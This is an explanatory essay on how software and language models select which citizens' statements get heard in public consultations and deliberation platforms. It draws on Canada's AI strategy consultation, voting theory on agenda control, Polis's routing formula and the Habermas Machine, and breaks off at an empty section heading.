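# How AI systems should choose which citizens are heard in public deliberation

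## Why does something have to decide which citizens are heard?

Public deliberation is discussion in which citizens weigh the reasons for and against a public decision before somebody makes it. A small group can do this in a room, but larger groups do it in writing. In a public consultation, a ministry or council publishes questions and anyone who wishes can send an answer. On newer online platforms, people also post short statements and vote on each other's. In every written format, a crowd writes far more than any of its members can read, so a person or a piece of software picks the part that participants and officials will see. The procedure for picking is called a selection rule. It usually produces a slate, the limited set of statements shown to a participant or an official. The operator is whoever runs the platform and can change its questions, rules, models or data.

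In October 2025 Canada's industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked the public what a new national AI strategy should include. Within a month, over 11,300 participants had submitted more than 64,600 responses to 26 questions. One official reading forty hours a week, at one minute per response, would need 27 weeks to read them all. The ministry instead used survey-analysis software and four language models to sort the responses by question, topic and sentiment, and staff checked and refined the results. The published summary, ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), covers the whole online consultation in three pages of themes.

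A government could hire more readers, but only up to a point. The UK runs about 600 consultations a year, and one that draws 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for three months, according to *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, a chapter in a 2026 OECD study. That is 400 responses per analyst per month. At that pace, the 1.9 million online submissions to France's 2019 national debate would have taken nearly 400 analyst-years. Even if a government paid for this, the minister would still read the analysts' digest, so the analysts would have chosen which citizens the minister heard, and the citizens would not have read one another.

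Deliberation requires people to read one another's views, and this is the part that scales worst. Ovadya (2023) points out in *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* that if a thousand people in a town hall all talk at once, the result is noise. Taking turns would last days, or decades with a million people. Printing, broadcasting and the internet made it cheap for one person to reach many. Plurality's *Augmented Deliberation* calls the reverse, one person taking in many views with some care, "broad listening", and that remains slow and expensive.

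### The arithmetic of attention

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, express the problem as a growth rate. If each of N participants writes one statement, there are N statements and N × N = N² possible judgements, one for every pairing of a person with a statement. Each person has time for only a fixed number of judgements, say b, so the crowd makes bN of them. The share of possible judgements that anyone ever makes is bN/N², or b/N, and it shrinks as the crowd grows. With b set at 50, perhaps ten minutes of clicking:

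| Participants | Statements | Possible judgements | Judgements made | Share made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.5% |

Asking people to judge more statements does not solve the problem for the larger crowd. To get back to half of all possible judgements, each of the 10,000 people would have to judge 5,000 statements, which would take almost 14 hours at ten seconds each.

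In the table, each statement still collects 50 judgements on average in both crowds. If the judges are chosen at random, that is enough to estimate a statement's true approval to within about 14 percentage points either way. But an operator who uses these estimates to pick ten winners from 10,000 statements will tend to favour those that scored highly by luck. If exactly half the public approved of every statement, the leading one would probably still show around 76 per cent approval. The problem is worse for small groups. A group that makes up 1 per cent of participants will supply at least one of the 50 judges for only about four statements in ten, so the platform has no evidence of what that group thinks about most statements.

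Operators can make better use of participants' limited attention. Konya and colleagues describe software that predicts missing judgements from the ones people made, and software that asks each participant about the statements where an answer would reduce uncertainty most. Both help operators estimate support, but neither gives citizens more time to read. Grossi (2026) argues in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that prediction also has a political drawback, because the platform attributes to people attitudes that they never agreed to.

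### How a deliberation platform works

Grossi describes a platform's work as a loop with three parts. The platform collects ideas, which are any short texts participants submit, sometimes alongside a few the operator wrote to start the discussion. It collects attitudes, usually by asking people to approve or reject what others submitted. Then it shows everyone the state of the discussion as a ranking, a short list, a map of opinion or a written digest. People respond with new ideas, and the loop repeats until time runs out. Ovadya describes nearly the same loop, calling its parts responding, evaluating and distilling, and notes that one pass can take five minutes in a live session or weeks on a website.

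Because of the loop, the statements that the platform shows in the first round affect later rounds. Only statements that people see can gather votes, prompt replies and influence what people write next. Grossi compares the loop to the rules of order in a parliament, which determine who says what and when.

The loop builds up an approval matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most of the table is empty. Here is a small one for an invented consultation on the future of a shopping street, in which six people have each judged two of four statements. A 1 means approval, a 0 means no approval, and a dash means the participant was not asked about that statement.

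| | A: close the street to cars at weekends | B: keep access for deliveries | C: add benches | D: fix the kerb that blocks wheelchairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Ben | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| Chloe | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Dev | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| Ewa | 0 | – | – | 1 |
| Farid | – | 1 | 0 | – |

Suppose the council will look at two statements. Counting approvals puts A first with four and leaves B and C tied at two. Ranking by the share of approvals among those asked puts D first, because the only person asked about it approved. A third method is to choose the pair that gives the most people at least one statement they approve of. That pair could be A and B, which adds Farid, or A and D, which adds Ewa, but not A and C, because Ben and Dev, who approve of C, also approve of A. So three defensible methods disagree about a table with 24 cells. The dashes matter as much as the method,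 because if the platform had shown D to the other five people, it might have had six approvals or still only one.

### Where a voice can be lost

A citizen's view can be lost at seven points before a decision is made: the framing of the question, admission, routing, ranking, clustering, summary and the handover to officials.

The way a consultation is framed affects how views are heard, even before anyone responds. The Canadian ministry sought input on how to accelerate the safe adoption of AI, scale up Canadian AI companies, strengthen infrastructure and build public trust. Anyone who thought the country should adopt less AI had to say so under a heading about adopting it faster. Many did, and the summary mentions deep scepticism, but it presents this as a caution about other people's plans.

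Admission covers deadlines, languages, logins and the filters that remove spam and abuse. The Canadian consultation was open for one month. Scassa observes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the government's expert task force published its reports well behind schedule, while the public got no extension. A short window favours people who already have an opinion and free time, and organisations with staff to write submissions. Of the 3,146 respondents who gave an age group, 5 per cent were 65 or older.

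Routing is the choice of which statements to show to which participants. A plain survey has no routing stage. Grossi distinguishes platforms that show everyone a common ranking from those that send different items to different people, as the open-source platform Polis does. A common ranking gives the whole group something shared to discuss, but few people scroll far down it. Individual routing spreads attention more widely, but no two participants read the same debate. With either method, participants have little time to judge a statement that arrives on the last afternoon.

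Ranking then determines which contributions appear at the top. If they are ranked by total support, the largest group can fill every visible place with versions of its own opinion, even when it is only slightly larger than the next largest group.

Clustering sorts people or texts into groups so that a reader can take in a handful of positions. Someone with an unusual mix of views may land in a group whose centre is far from anything they believe. Clustering can also put texts in the wrong group. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports in *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* that the Canadian ministry wanted its pipeline to sort at least 90 per cent of responses correctly. With 64,600 responses, that target would allow up to 6,460 to be missorted. The ministry did not explain how it had measured success, or publish its prompts.

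Summarizing removes most of the text, and the Canadian summary gave no numbers. Readers learned that respondents "strongly emphasized" talent and worried about the environment, but not how many did either. BetaKit counted keywords in the raw submissions, which the government had published, and found language about economic benefits in 35.6 per cent of entries and language about harms in 34.6 per cent. Keyword counts are crude, since someone who writes "privacy" may not be alarmed about it, but they give readers a sense of proportion that the official summary lacked.

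*Democracy's Compression Problem*, a 2026 Reboot Democracy essay by Beth Simone Noveck, who trains public servants in running consultations, treats this as a general hazard because any compression of public input determines what an institution learns. Noveck wants summaries that preserve disagreement, that readers can trace back to the original words, and that the people they describe can contest. In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist found that the Canadian government's digest of 32 expert reports did not preserve disagreement. Scassa's complaint was about time, whereas Geist objects that the digest presented experts who disagreed sharply over how fast and how broadly to regulate as agreeing on the importance of trust. Geist's evidence is somewhat weak because it rests largely on comparing the government's AI-assisted summary with summaries from two other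 AI tools, but the reports are public, so anyone can check the claim against them.

The last stage is the handover, when an official reads the slate or the digest and decides what, if anything, follows from it. Konya and colleagues warn that an official with an interest in the outcome can easily bend the result at this stage. Citizens seem to suspect this too. In a 2023 survey cited by the OECD, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation. A selection rule cannot by itself stop officials from bending or ignoring the result.

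### How much of this AI already does

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) is the widest recent survey of how AI is used in citizen participation. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, helped to design and pay for it. The survey covers 50 cases from 22 countries, sorted into nine types of use, and the foundation's policy brief of the same title and year gives the counts. Fifteen cases were "sense-making", or software that groups, labels and summarises what citizens wrote. Nine were chatbots that guide people through a process, and eight were translation. The other six types, which include moderation and the facilitation of live discussion, account for the remaining 18.

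So the most common use in the collection is also the one that most directly affects who gets heard. We can't tell from the study how common it is among consultations in general. The researchers state that their findings do not generalise, and they found their cases by desk research, which tends to turn up projects that somebody wanted to publicise. Most of the adoption they describe is ad hoc or in pilots, with local government in the lead.

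The British government built a tool called Consult that extracts themes from consultation responses and sorts the responses into them. The OECD reports that in tests on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, the tool identified themes well and sped up the analysts' work, but had difficulty detecting missing themes. This matters because people's points go unread if their theme is missing. By July 2026, more teams wanted the tool than the government could serve, and the government announced in *Consult* (2026) that it was running a waitlist ahead of a full rollout across government in 2027.

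### What a selection rule should achieve

Any procedure that distributes public attention will attract people who want more than their share. In a sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants. In collusion, accounts, including those of real people, coordinate and gain more influence than the rule was meant to allow. In capture, an organised interest or the operator has lasting control of the selection.

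Keeping such people out is only one of several aims, and the others already conflict with each other. Ovadya asks that every response get a fair hearing and that the "best" ones represent the group, but deliberately leaves "best" undefined. It could mean the most votes, the most votes across a political divide, or something else. The shopping street example shows why it is hard to settle on one definition.

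The obvious starting point is equal voice, which counts each person's approval the same. Under this rule, closing the street at weekends wins. But suppose Ewa uses a wheelchair. Whether she can shop there at all may depend on the kerb, while Ben and Dev would just like a bench. A table of ones and zeros can't record that difference, so a rule that gives weight to intensity needs some further signal of how much people care.

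Covering the range of reasons is a separate goal. The council might want to hear about the kerb even if Ewa were only mildly annoyed, because the council did not know the kerb was a problem. Ovadya argues that insights like this often come from the people closest to an issue, many of whom have little reach. On this view, ten statements of the same popular reason count for roughly as much as one, and a good reason from a single person can deserve a place.

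Bridging rules look for common ground by favouring statements approved by people who usually disagree, which can help a divided council find a way forward. Such statements are rare on divisive questions, and Konya and colleagues note that participants may not write any. A slate of only points of agreement would also hide the disagreement over closing the street, which the council presumably needs to know about.

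All of these rules are open to manipulation, because people can fake whatever a rule rewards. If every account counts equally, people gain influence by creating extra accounts. If stronger feelings count for more, people have a reason to exaggerate, unless making a strong claim requires them to give something up. If places are set aside for unusual reasons, a campaign that knows this can present one demand as a dozen different ones. Under a bridging rule, people can gain influence by building a voting record that looks like the other side's.

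## How much power does control of the agenda give?

The operator has more freedom than participants who try to game a selection rule, because they have to work within the rule while the operator decides what people judge and when. Political scientists call this agenda control, meaning power over which options a group considers, in what order, or against what default. They have studied it mostly in legislatures, committees and referendums, where a vote settles the matter. Deliberation platforms take no binding votes, so only some of the findings carry over.

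### When the order of votes picks the winner

Imagine that a council has money for one improvement to its shopping street, and that its three councillors rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | statue | trees | benches |
| Hugo | trees | benches | statue |
| Iris | benches | statue | trees |

Gita and Iris prefer the statue to trees, Gita and Hugo prefer trees to benches, and Hugo and Iris prefer benches to the statue. This is a majority cycle, in which every option loses to another by two votes to one.

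A chair who never votes can now choose the result. If the council votes first on trees against benches, trees win and then lose to the statue. If it starts with benches against the statue, benches win and then lose to trees. If it starts with the statue against trees, the statue wins and then loses to benches. As long as the councillors vote honestly each time, the option the chair holds back until last wins.

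With three voters, three options and rankings drawn at random, a cycle occurs in one of every 18 draws on average. Real opinions aren't random, and some questions rarely produce cycles. If the only question is how much to spend, most people have a favourite amount and like other amounts less the further they are from it. The median voter's favourite amount, which has as many people wanting more as wanting less, then beats every alternative.

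Decisions with more than one dimension are much less orderly. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved the best-known result about them. The theorem has four conditions:

- The options are points in a space of at least two dimensions, such as how much to spend on a street and how many hours a week to close it to cars.
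- Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies closer to it.
- Voters choose honestly in each pairing, without thinking about later votes.
- There is no option that can hold its own against every other in a majority vote.

When all four hold, someone who controls the agenda can start at any point and reach any other through a series of proposals, each of which beats the one before.

The last condition nearly always holds. In two dimensions, an unbeatable option exists only if every line that splits the voters in half runs through the same point. Three voters at the corners of a triangle have no such point. Even when such a point exists, a small change in one person's opinion will usually eliminate it.

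McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, later dropped the assumption about distance. The result still holds if preferences are continuous and no two people's preferences coincide over any small region of the space. McKelvey points out that an agenda can even end at an option that every voter likes less than another available one.

The theorem proves that a path exists, but to use it the chair would have to know what everybody wants, and the voters would have to sit through all the votes without catching on. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that geometry also limits the chair. They use the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line splitting the voters in half. A single vote can move the outcome further from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. If the radius is 1, getting from the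 centre to an option 20 units away takes at least ten votes, and one proposal at the centre would then undo them all. So outcomes tend to end up near the middle of opinion unless the chair can stop anyone else from making proposals.

### The flying club

In the 1970s Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. As they recall in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members still disagreed strongly, and the club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine drew up an agenda, a sequence of questions meant to lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet.

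One meeting can't show what the club would have done under another agenda. Plott and Levine therefore ran laboratory experiments in which they paid each participant according to which option the group chose. This let them set everyone's ranking of the options in advance and give different groups the same rankings. Each vote divided the remaining options into two sets and eliminated one. Groups with the same rankings reached different decisions when they followed different agendas.

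Voting between sets of options is harder than voting between single options, which helps to explain the result. Some people vote for the set that contains their favourite, some vote against the set that contains the option they like least, and some judge each set by the average of its options. Someone who can guess how many people will do each can design the sets to influence the outcome. Real committees do something similar. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977), Levine and Plott's earlier article, observes that groups with many options often narrow them first, through a committee report, by common consent or by the chairman's decision.

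Participants in these experiments could barely talk to one another. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), which reports a follow-up, accepts that the agenda can be a major influence under those conditions but leaves open whether this holds more widely. People who can talk may notice how a sequence of questions is influencing them, or agree to vote together.

Committee members may also tolerate a chair who uses the agenda for personal advantage. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* reports an experiment in which committees voted on a known series of yes-or-no proposals, and in some groups a chair chose the order. Chairs arranged the order to suit themselves. Members still traded votes with one another and did little to punish the chair, partly because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did.

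### Take it or leave it

A proposer can have a great deal of power even when only one vote is held and there is no cycle. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget and is the only person who can propose one. Voters can accept the proposal or fall back on a default set by law.

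Suppose the default is 20, the median voter wants 50, and each voter prefers whichever budget is closer to the one they want. The superintendent can propose 80. Both 80 and 20 are 30 away from what the median voter wants, and the model counts a tie as a yes. Everyone who wants more than 50 also prefers 80 to 20, so the budget passes. A proposal of 81 would fail. A proposal of 50 would beat both 20 and 80, but only the superintendent can make proposals.

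With the same median voter, other defaults give these results:

| Default | Largest budget the superintendent can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 (the default stands) |
| 70 | 70 (the default stands) |

When the default is below the median, lowering it by one unit raises the most the superintendent can get by one unit. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will approve for a new one, and if it is bad enough, they will approve a sum they all consider too high. By ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, the best size for a new bridge, if one is worth building at all, does not depend on the condition of the old one.

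Romer and Rosenthal warn that trying to restrain an agency by setting its budget to zero each year unless the legislature renews it could backfire. If the agency provides a service that people can't do without, it could ask for a large budget, since the alternative would be no funding at all.

Researchers could test the theory in Oregon because state law tied each school district's default to its 1916 tax base, plus 6 per cent a year. By the 1970s the default in many districts was too low to keep the schools open, and in some it was zero. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. They estimated that schools needed about $211 per pupil to operate. Districts with a default just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3 per cent larger than districts just above it, other things being equal.

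The estimate is rough because its standard error allows for anything from about 4 to 25 per cent, and the districts compared may have differed in ways the model left out. But other details fit the idea that superintendents asked for as much as possible. On average, 53 per cent of voters approved the first proposal, close to the bare majority this would produce. Of the 42 districts that lost their first vote, 16 put the same budget to the voters again and three asked for slightly more. All 111 districts had passed a budget by the fourth attempt. Ladha and colleagues suggest that later votes brought out more parents who feared that the schools would close.

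Better evidence came when the state changed the rule. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected a budget could still spend at least as much as it had the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" made it much harder for proposers to win large budgets by threatening something worse. Proposers still had the sole right to propose, so most of their power must have come from the default, meaning what happened if voters said no.

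Some proposers use this power more than others. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that, among 544 school districts in New York, large ones behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) found that large districts in Oregon also relied on inadequate defaults to get their budgets through. Perhaps voters in small districts know the school board well enough that its members would be embarrassed to threaten them, though neither result establishes that.

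### Keeping a matter off the agenda

If the default is 20 and the superintendent is happy with 20, the superintendent's easiest course is to propose nothing. The median voter still wants 50, but because no vote is held, there is no record that anyone lost.

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this point about politics in general in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Their colleagues had been measuring power by counting who won contested decisions. Bachrach and Baratz replied that people also have power if they can confine public debate to questions that don't threaten them. They describe a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. The professor might fear looking disloyal or expect to have no allies, but in either case the minutes would record no complaint about the policy.

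Critics answered that anyone can claim to see power in things that didn't happen. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins looked for evidence of it by counting how often the US House of Representatives passed a bill that most members of a given party had opposed in the final vote. This almost never happened to the majority party but often happened to the minority. They concluded that majority leaders use their control of committees and the timetable to stop bills from reaching the floor if they would split the party.

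The figures are weaker evidence of agenda power than they look. A party with more than half the seats would lose few votes even if any member could bring up any bill, because the median member would usually belong to it. To tell whether the party wins because it controls the agenda or because it holds a majority, we would need to know which of the blocked bills would have passed, and those bills never reached a vote.

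Consultations have the same problem in a milder form. The Canadian consultation recorded objections to faster adoption of AI, but nobody can count the people who read the questions and decided the matter was already settled.

### Voters who think ahead

McKelvey assumes naive voters, who vote for any proposal they prefer to the last one without considering where the series is heading. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that voters who look ahead can limit the chair's power, provided the chair must announce the whole sequence of proposals in advance.

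Adding a fourth option for the street, keeping the money, shows how. All three councillors rank it just above the statue and otherwise keep their order, so it is Gita's first choice, Iris's second and Hugo's third. The chair ranks the statue first, then trees, then benches, and puts keeping the money, which is the default, last.

If the councillors are naive, the chair can propose benches, then trees, then the statue, and each will pass. But councillors who know the whole schedule will refuse. The chair's best option is then to announce a vote between trees and keeping the money, followed by a vote between the winner and benches. Trees will win the second vote if they win the first, and otherwise benches will win. The first vote is therefore a choice between trees and benches, and trees win it, even though Gita and Iris would rather keep the money than plant trees.

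The statue is out of reach because keeping the money "covers" it. This means that a majority prefers keeping the money to the statue, and that benches, the only option that beats keeping the money, also beat the statue. Shepsle and Weingast proved that a fixed sequence of votes can never lead forward-looking voters to an option that the default covers. This protection depends partly on the kind of agenda. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) points out that the theory had considered only sequences in which each winner faces the next proposal. Ordinary parliamentary practice allows other kinds of agenda, and these have more influence, even over strategic voters.

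*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) drops a different assumption, that the chair announces the sequence of proposals in advance. Real chairs often see how a vote goes and then decide what to propose next. This turns out to strengthen the chair, even though the chair can no longer make binding promises or threats.

Give the chair three rounds. In each, the chair proposes whatever he or she likes best among the options that beat the current default. Everyone can work out what will follow:

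| Round | Default | Chair proposes | Final result if it passes | Final result if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep the money | benches | statue | trees |
| 2 | benches | trees | statue | trees |
| 3 | trees | statue | statue | trees |

In every round, the councillors are in effect choosing between the statue and trees. Gita and Iris prefer the statue, so the chair wins all three votes. The council buys a statue, even though all three councillors understand what is going on and would rather have kept the money.

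Ali and colleagues prove that this generalises. Given enough rounds, the chair gets their favourite option from any starting point if, for every other option, there is an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer. This condition nearly always holds when the decision has three or more dimensions, or when the chair can add money for particular groups to a proposal. It usually fails in one or two dimensions, which gives a chair a reason to combine separate questions into one decision.

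The proof assumes that there is a deadline and that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, which is rarely true. In other models that Ali and colleagues cite, the group can reopen the question indefinitely, and the chair has much less power. A chair may therefore gain from insisting on a deadline.

### Why real decisions are steadier than the theorems

Political decisions are mostly stable, though they ought to change often if chairs could lead groups to any outcome. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) attributes this stability to procedure. Suppose the council votes separately on the street budget and the hours of closure. The median view wins on each question, and no one can start a cycle because no one may propose a new combination of the two. Fixed committee remits and rules about which amendments are allowed have this effect.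 But whoever decides that the budget and the hours are separate questions still controls part of the agenda, and someone who would accept the closure only if it came with money for buses has no way to say so.

Another reply is that cycles are rare. The political scientist William Riker had argued that the theorems undermine any claim that a vote reveals the will of the people. According to Ingham (2013), the main response, which Gerry Mackie developed in most detail, is to dispute the factual premise that such paradoxes are frequent and unavoidable. The school budgets suggest that this reply is only partial, because Oregon's superintendents could influence the outcome without a cycle, as long as the default was bad and only they could make proposals.

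The most important reply here is that deliberation can prevent cycles, even if it doesn't make people agree. It is enough that they come to see the options as lying along the same line, say from cheapest to most expensive, and that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. These preferences are called single-peaked, and with them the median voter's favourite beats every other option. With three options, a simple test is whether there is one that nobody ranks last. The councillors fail this test because the statue, the trees and the benches each come last for somebody in the original ranking.

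*Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with data from Deliberative Polls, where a sample of the public answers questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in moderated groups, and answers the questions again. For each set of options, the researchers found the ordering that fitted the most people and measured the share whose rankings were single-peaked along it. For the three councillors, that share would be two-thirds. In the polls, this share generally rose after deliberation, and it rose more on issues that had received less public attention and among people who had learned more.

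This is evidence that discussion can reduce the room for manipulation, but it comes from a setting where the organisers chose the options, wrote the briefing and trained the moderators. If the briefing describes a choice as one between spending and saving, participants may well come to see it that way. That would make their preferences more orderly, but it would also be a form of agenda control. The effect seems to come from learning, and people learn much less on a website where they react to short texts for a few minutes.

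### What carries over to a platform that takes no binding vote

McKelvey's theorem and the result of Ali and colleagues both depend on votes that eliminate options. On a deliberation platform, people can approve of both the trees and the benches, and approving one doesn't eliminate the other. An operator therefore can't lead participants through a cycle by having them eliminate one option at a time.

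The cycle can still matter when the council receives the slate. If the slate has two options and the council votes between them, then in the original example the operator picks the winner by leaving one option out. Leaving out the benches makes the statue win, leaving out the statue makes the trees win, and leaving out the trees makes the benches win. The operator could defend any of the three slates on the ground that a majority prefers its winner to the other option shown.

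Romer and Rosenthal's model applies less directly. A participant who dislikes every statement on the screen loses nothing by rejecting them all, so the operator has no threat comparable to closing a school. Participants can also usually submit their own statements, but these limit the operator's control of the agenda only if other participants see them.

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examines agenda control in 119 Polis conversations, each with at least 100 recorded voters in the original data. Operators wrote a median of 23 statements before opening a conversation. They then rejected about 45 per cent of the statements that participants submitted, without telling their writers. A few very large conversations inflate that figure. The typical share was 14 per cent where participants had a short list of statements to vote on and 30 per cent where the list was long. Many of the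 rejections may have been sensible. Statements that received votes before being removed had drawn more passes than comparable statements but not clearly more disagreement, which suggests that operators were mostly removing confusing or irrelevant statements.

Surviving moderation doesn't guarantee an audience. In the conversations with long lists, the median participant judged 15 per cent of the available statements in a first visit. Polis chooses which ones by a weighted lottery, and Gelauff recovered the intended weights from the source code:

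priority = [(1 − p) × a × (E + 1) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

S is the number of responses a statement has received. The term a is roughly the share of people who agreed, and p is roughly the share who passed. Each is calculated as the number of people who gave that response plus one, divided by S plus two. E measures how strongly the statement separates the opinion groups the software has found. The last term gives new statements a temporary boost.

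The formula favours statements that divide the groups, but strongly penalises those few people agree with. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with has 121 times the priority of one everyone disagreed with, if E is the same. After 30 votes the ratio is 961. The formula also lowers the priority of statements that people pass on. If the first five people to see a statement all agree with it, it will have 1,296 times the priority of one that its first five viewers all pass on, again if E is the same. The five who passed may have done so because the statement was about something they had never come across, like the kerb that blocks wheelchairs.

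This is a form of agenda control that needs no chair and no intent, and most operators have probably never seen the formula. It resembles gatekeeping more than McKelvey's sequences, because an unpopular view can drop out of sight before its supporters have had a chance to persuade anyone. Polis participants also can't reply to one another, so they are closer to the near-silent committees in Plott and Levine's laboratory than to members arguing at a club meeting.

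It is harder to establish whether the choice of statements changes what people think. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports a test on a platform where participants said whether they supported a policy, judged each of its clauses, and then answered the first question again. Support rose every time. The researchers take this as basic evidence of deliberation. But everyone judged the clauses, so there was no comparison group, and the same rise could have come from answering the question twice or from reading the policy's own wording for several minutes. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether people thought harder or were steered by the material.

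To tell these apart, researchers would have to randomly vary what people see. Polis came close to doing this by accident when a bug made it give every statement the same priority from March 2025 to July 2026. Gelauff found that 84 per cent of participants' approved statements had majority agreement among those who voted on them. To learn how much of that agreement comes from the routing, Gelauff suggests comparing conversations held under the bug with the others. Researchers would first have to work out which conversations the bug affected, because the exported data doesn't record what each participant was shown.

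## Does AI that reads everything, or speaks for citizens, remove the problem?

Polis rations statements because each participant will judge only a small share of them. A language model can read far more. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, estimate that the amount of text the largest models can consider at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, estimates that grouping 50,000 people's contributions, drafting a summary and checking it against its sources would cost only about $800 in computing.

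The optimistic case is that if a model can read every submission, nobody has to go unheard because there was no one to read theirs. A model can also pick out a point that only one person made, such as a kerb that blocks wheelchairs, and explain it to the council. This would be an improvement on an analyst who has 400 responses to get through that month.

### The summary is still short

Even if AI reads every response, somebody has to read what it writes. In Canada's AI consultation, the government reduced each topic to a few sentences. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examined two of these summaries, each six sentences long. The one on education and skills covered 2,496 usable English responses, an average of 416 per sentence.

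Much of what people send in is hard to summarise. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed US federal rules, found that commenters often show expertise, provide evidence and address particular provisions. A summary organised by broad themes discards this detail, which is often what an official could act on.

An official could skip the summary and question a model that has read everything. That helps when the official knows what to ask, but an official who has never heard of the kerb won't ask about it. If the model raises things the official should know without being asked, it must choose them from thousands of candidates, so it needs a selection rule.

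### The Habermas Machine

Some systems ask a model to write a statement that the participants themselves could endorse, instead of a digest for officials. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which researchers mostly at Google DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built it, explain the procedure:

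1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, called a reward model, uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The leading candidates go to the participants, who rank them for real.
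5. Participants write critiques of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and repeats the election. Participants then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. It uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the candidate statements in pairs. Suppose that of nine rankings, seven put statement A above B, six put B above C, and five put C above A. This is a majority cycle like the one over the statue, the trees and the benches. Under the Schulze method, the strength of a chain of majorities is the size of its smallest majority. The chain from A to C through B has a strength of six, and C's direct majority over A has a strength of only five, so A wins. In general, the winner is a candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as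 that rival's strongest chain back.

The method compares every pair of candidates at once, so nobody can pick the winner by choosing the order of votes. But the model that drafts the candidates still determines which options exist. According to Tessler and colleagues, the 2024 system had no special mechanism to make its candidates diverse or representative, beyond avoiding exact duplicates.

More than 5,700 people took part in the evaluations, and according to Zaghouani, just over 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest lead, though the AI took seconds rather than the several minutes the mediators needed. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers then repeated the exercise with a representative sample of the UK public. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses the data, describes three weekly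 one-hour sessions on nine questions, without the expert testimony that a real citizens' assembly would hear.

Encouragingly, a model that drafts common ground doesn't inevitably side with the majority. After receiving the opinions, the machine weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers. It gave minority views more than their share of weight after receiving the critiques, perhaps because people who already liked the statement had less to criticise.

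But these groups had at most five people, and a statement that five people can accept may have room for everyone's main point. Tessler and colleagues warn that with thousands of people, a system that aims for endorsement might produce short, bland statements. They suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then within each group of ten tables, and then among the ten groups. People could inspect the statement at each level, which is easier than checking one statement against a thousand opinions.

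The seating plan would strongly affect which concerns survive. Suppose 100 of the thousand residents want the kerb fixed, and one of them sits at each table. If every table's statement omits that one person's point, the kerb disappears in the first round. If the same 100 people fill ten tables of their own, ten statements will be about the kerb. Nobody has yet shown how the layered version works with a real crowd.

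The system also counts the reward model's predictions of people's preferences as their votes. In the 2024 tests, a small, older model fine-tuned on participants' own rankings predicted preferences better than a large general one, so the predictions depend heavily on whose rankings the developers collected. The 2,110 people in the training sample included too few over-65s. If the predictions are less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, the votes counted for them will be wrong more often.

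Alessandro Volpe, whose objection Zaghouani discusses, thinks deliberation should not aim at consensus. Habermas did not argue that it should, and a process built to produce agreement may leave people unable to contest how it represents them.

### What AI summaries leave out

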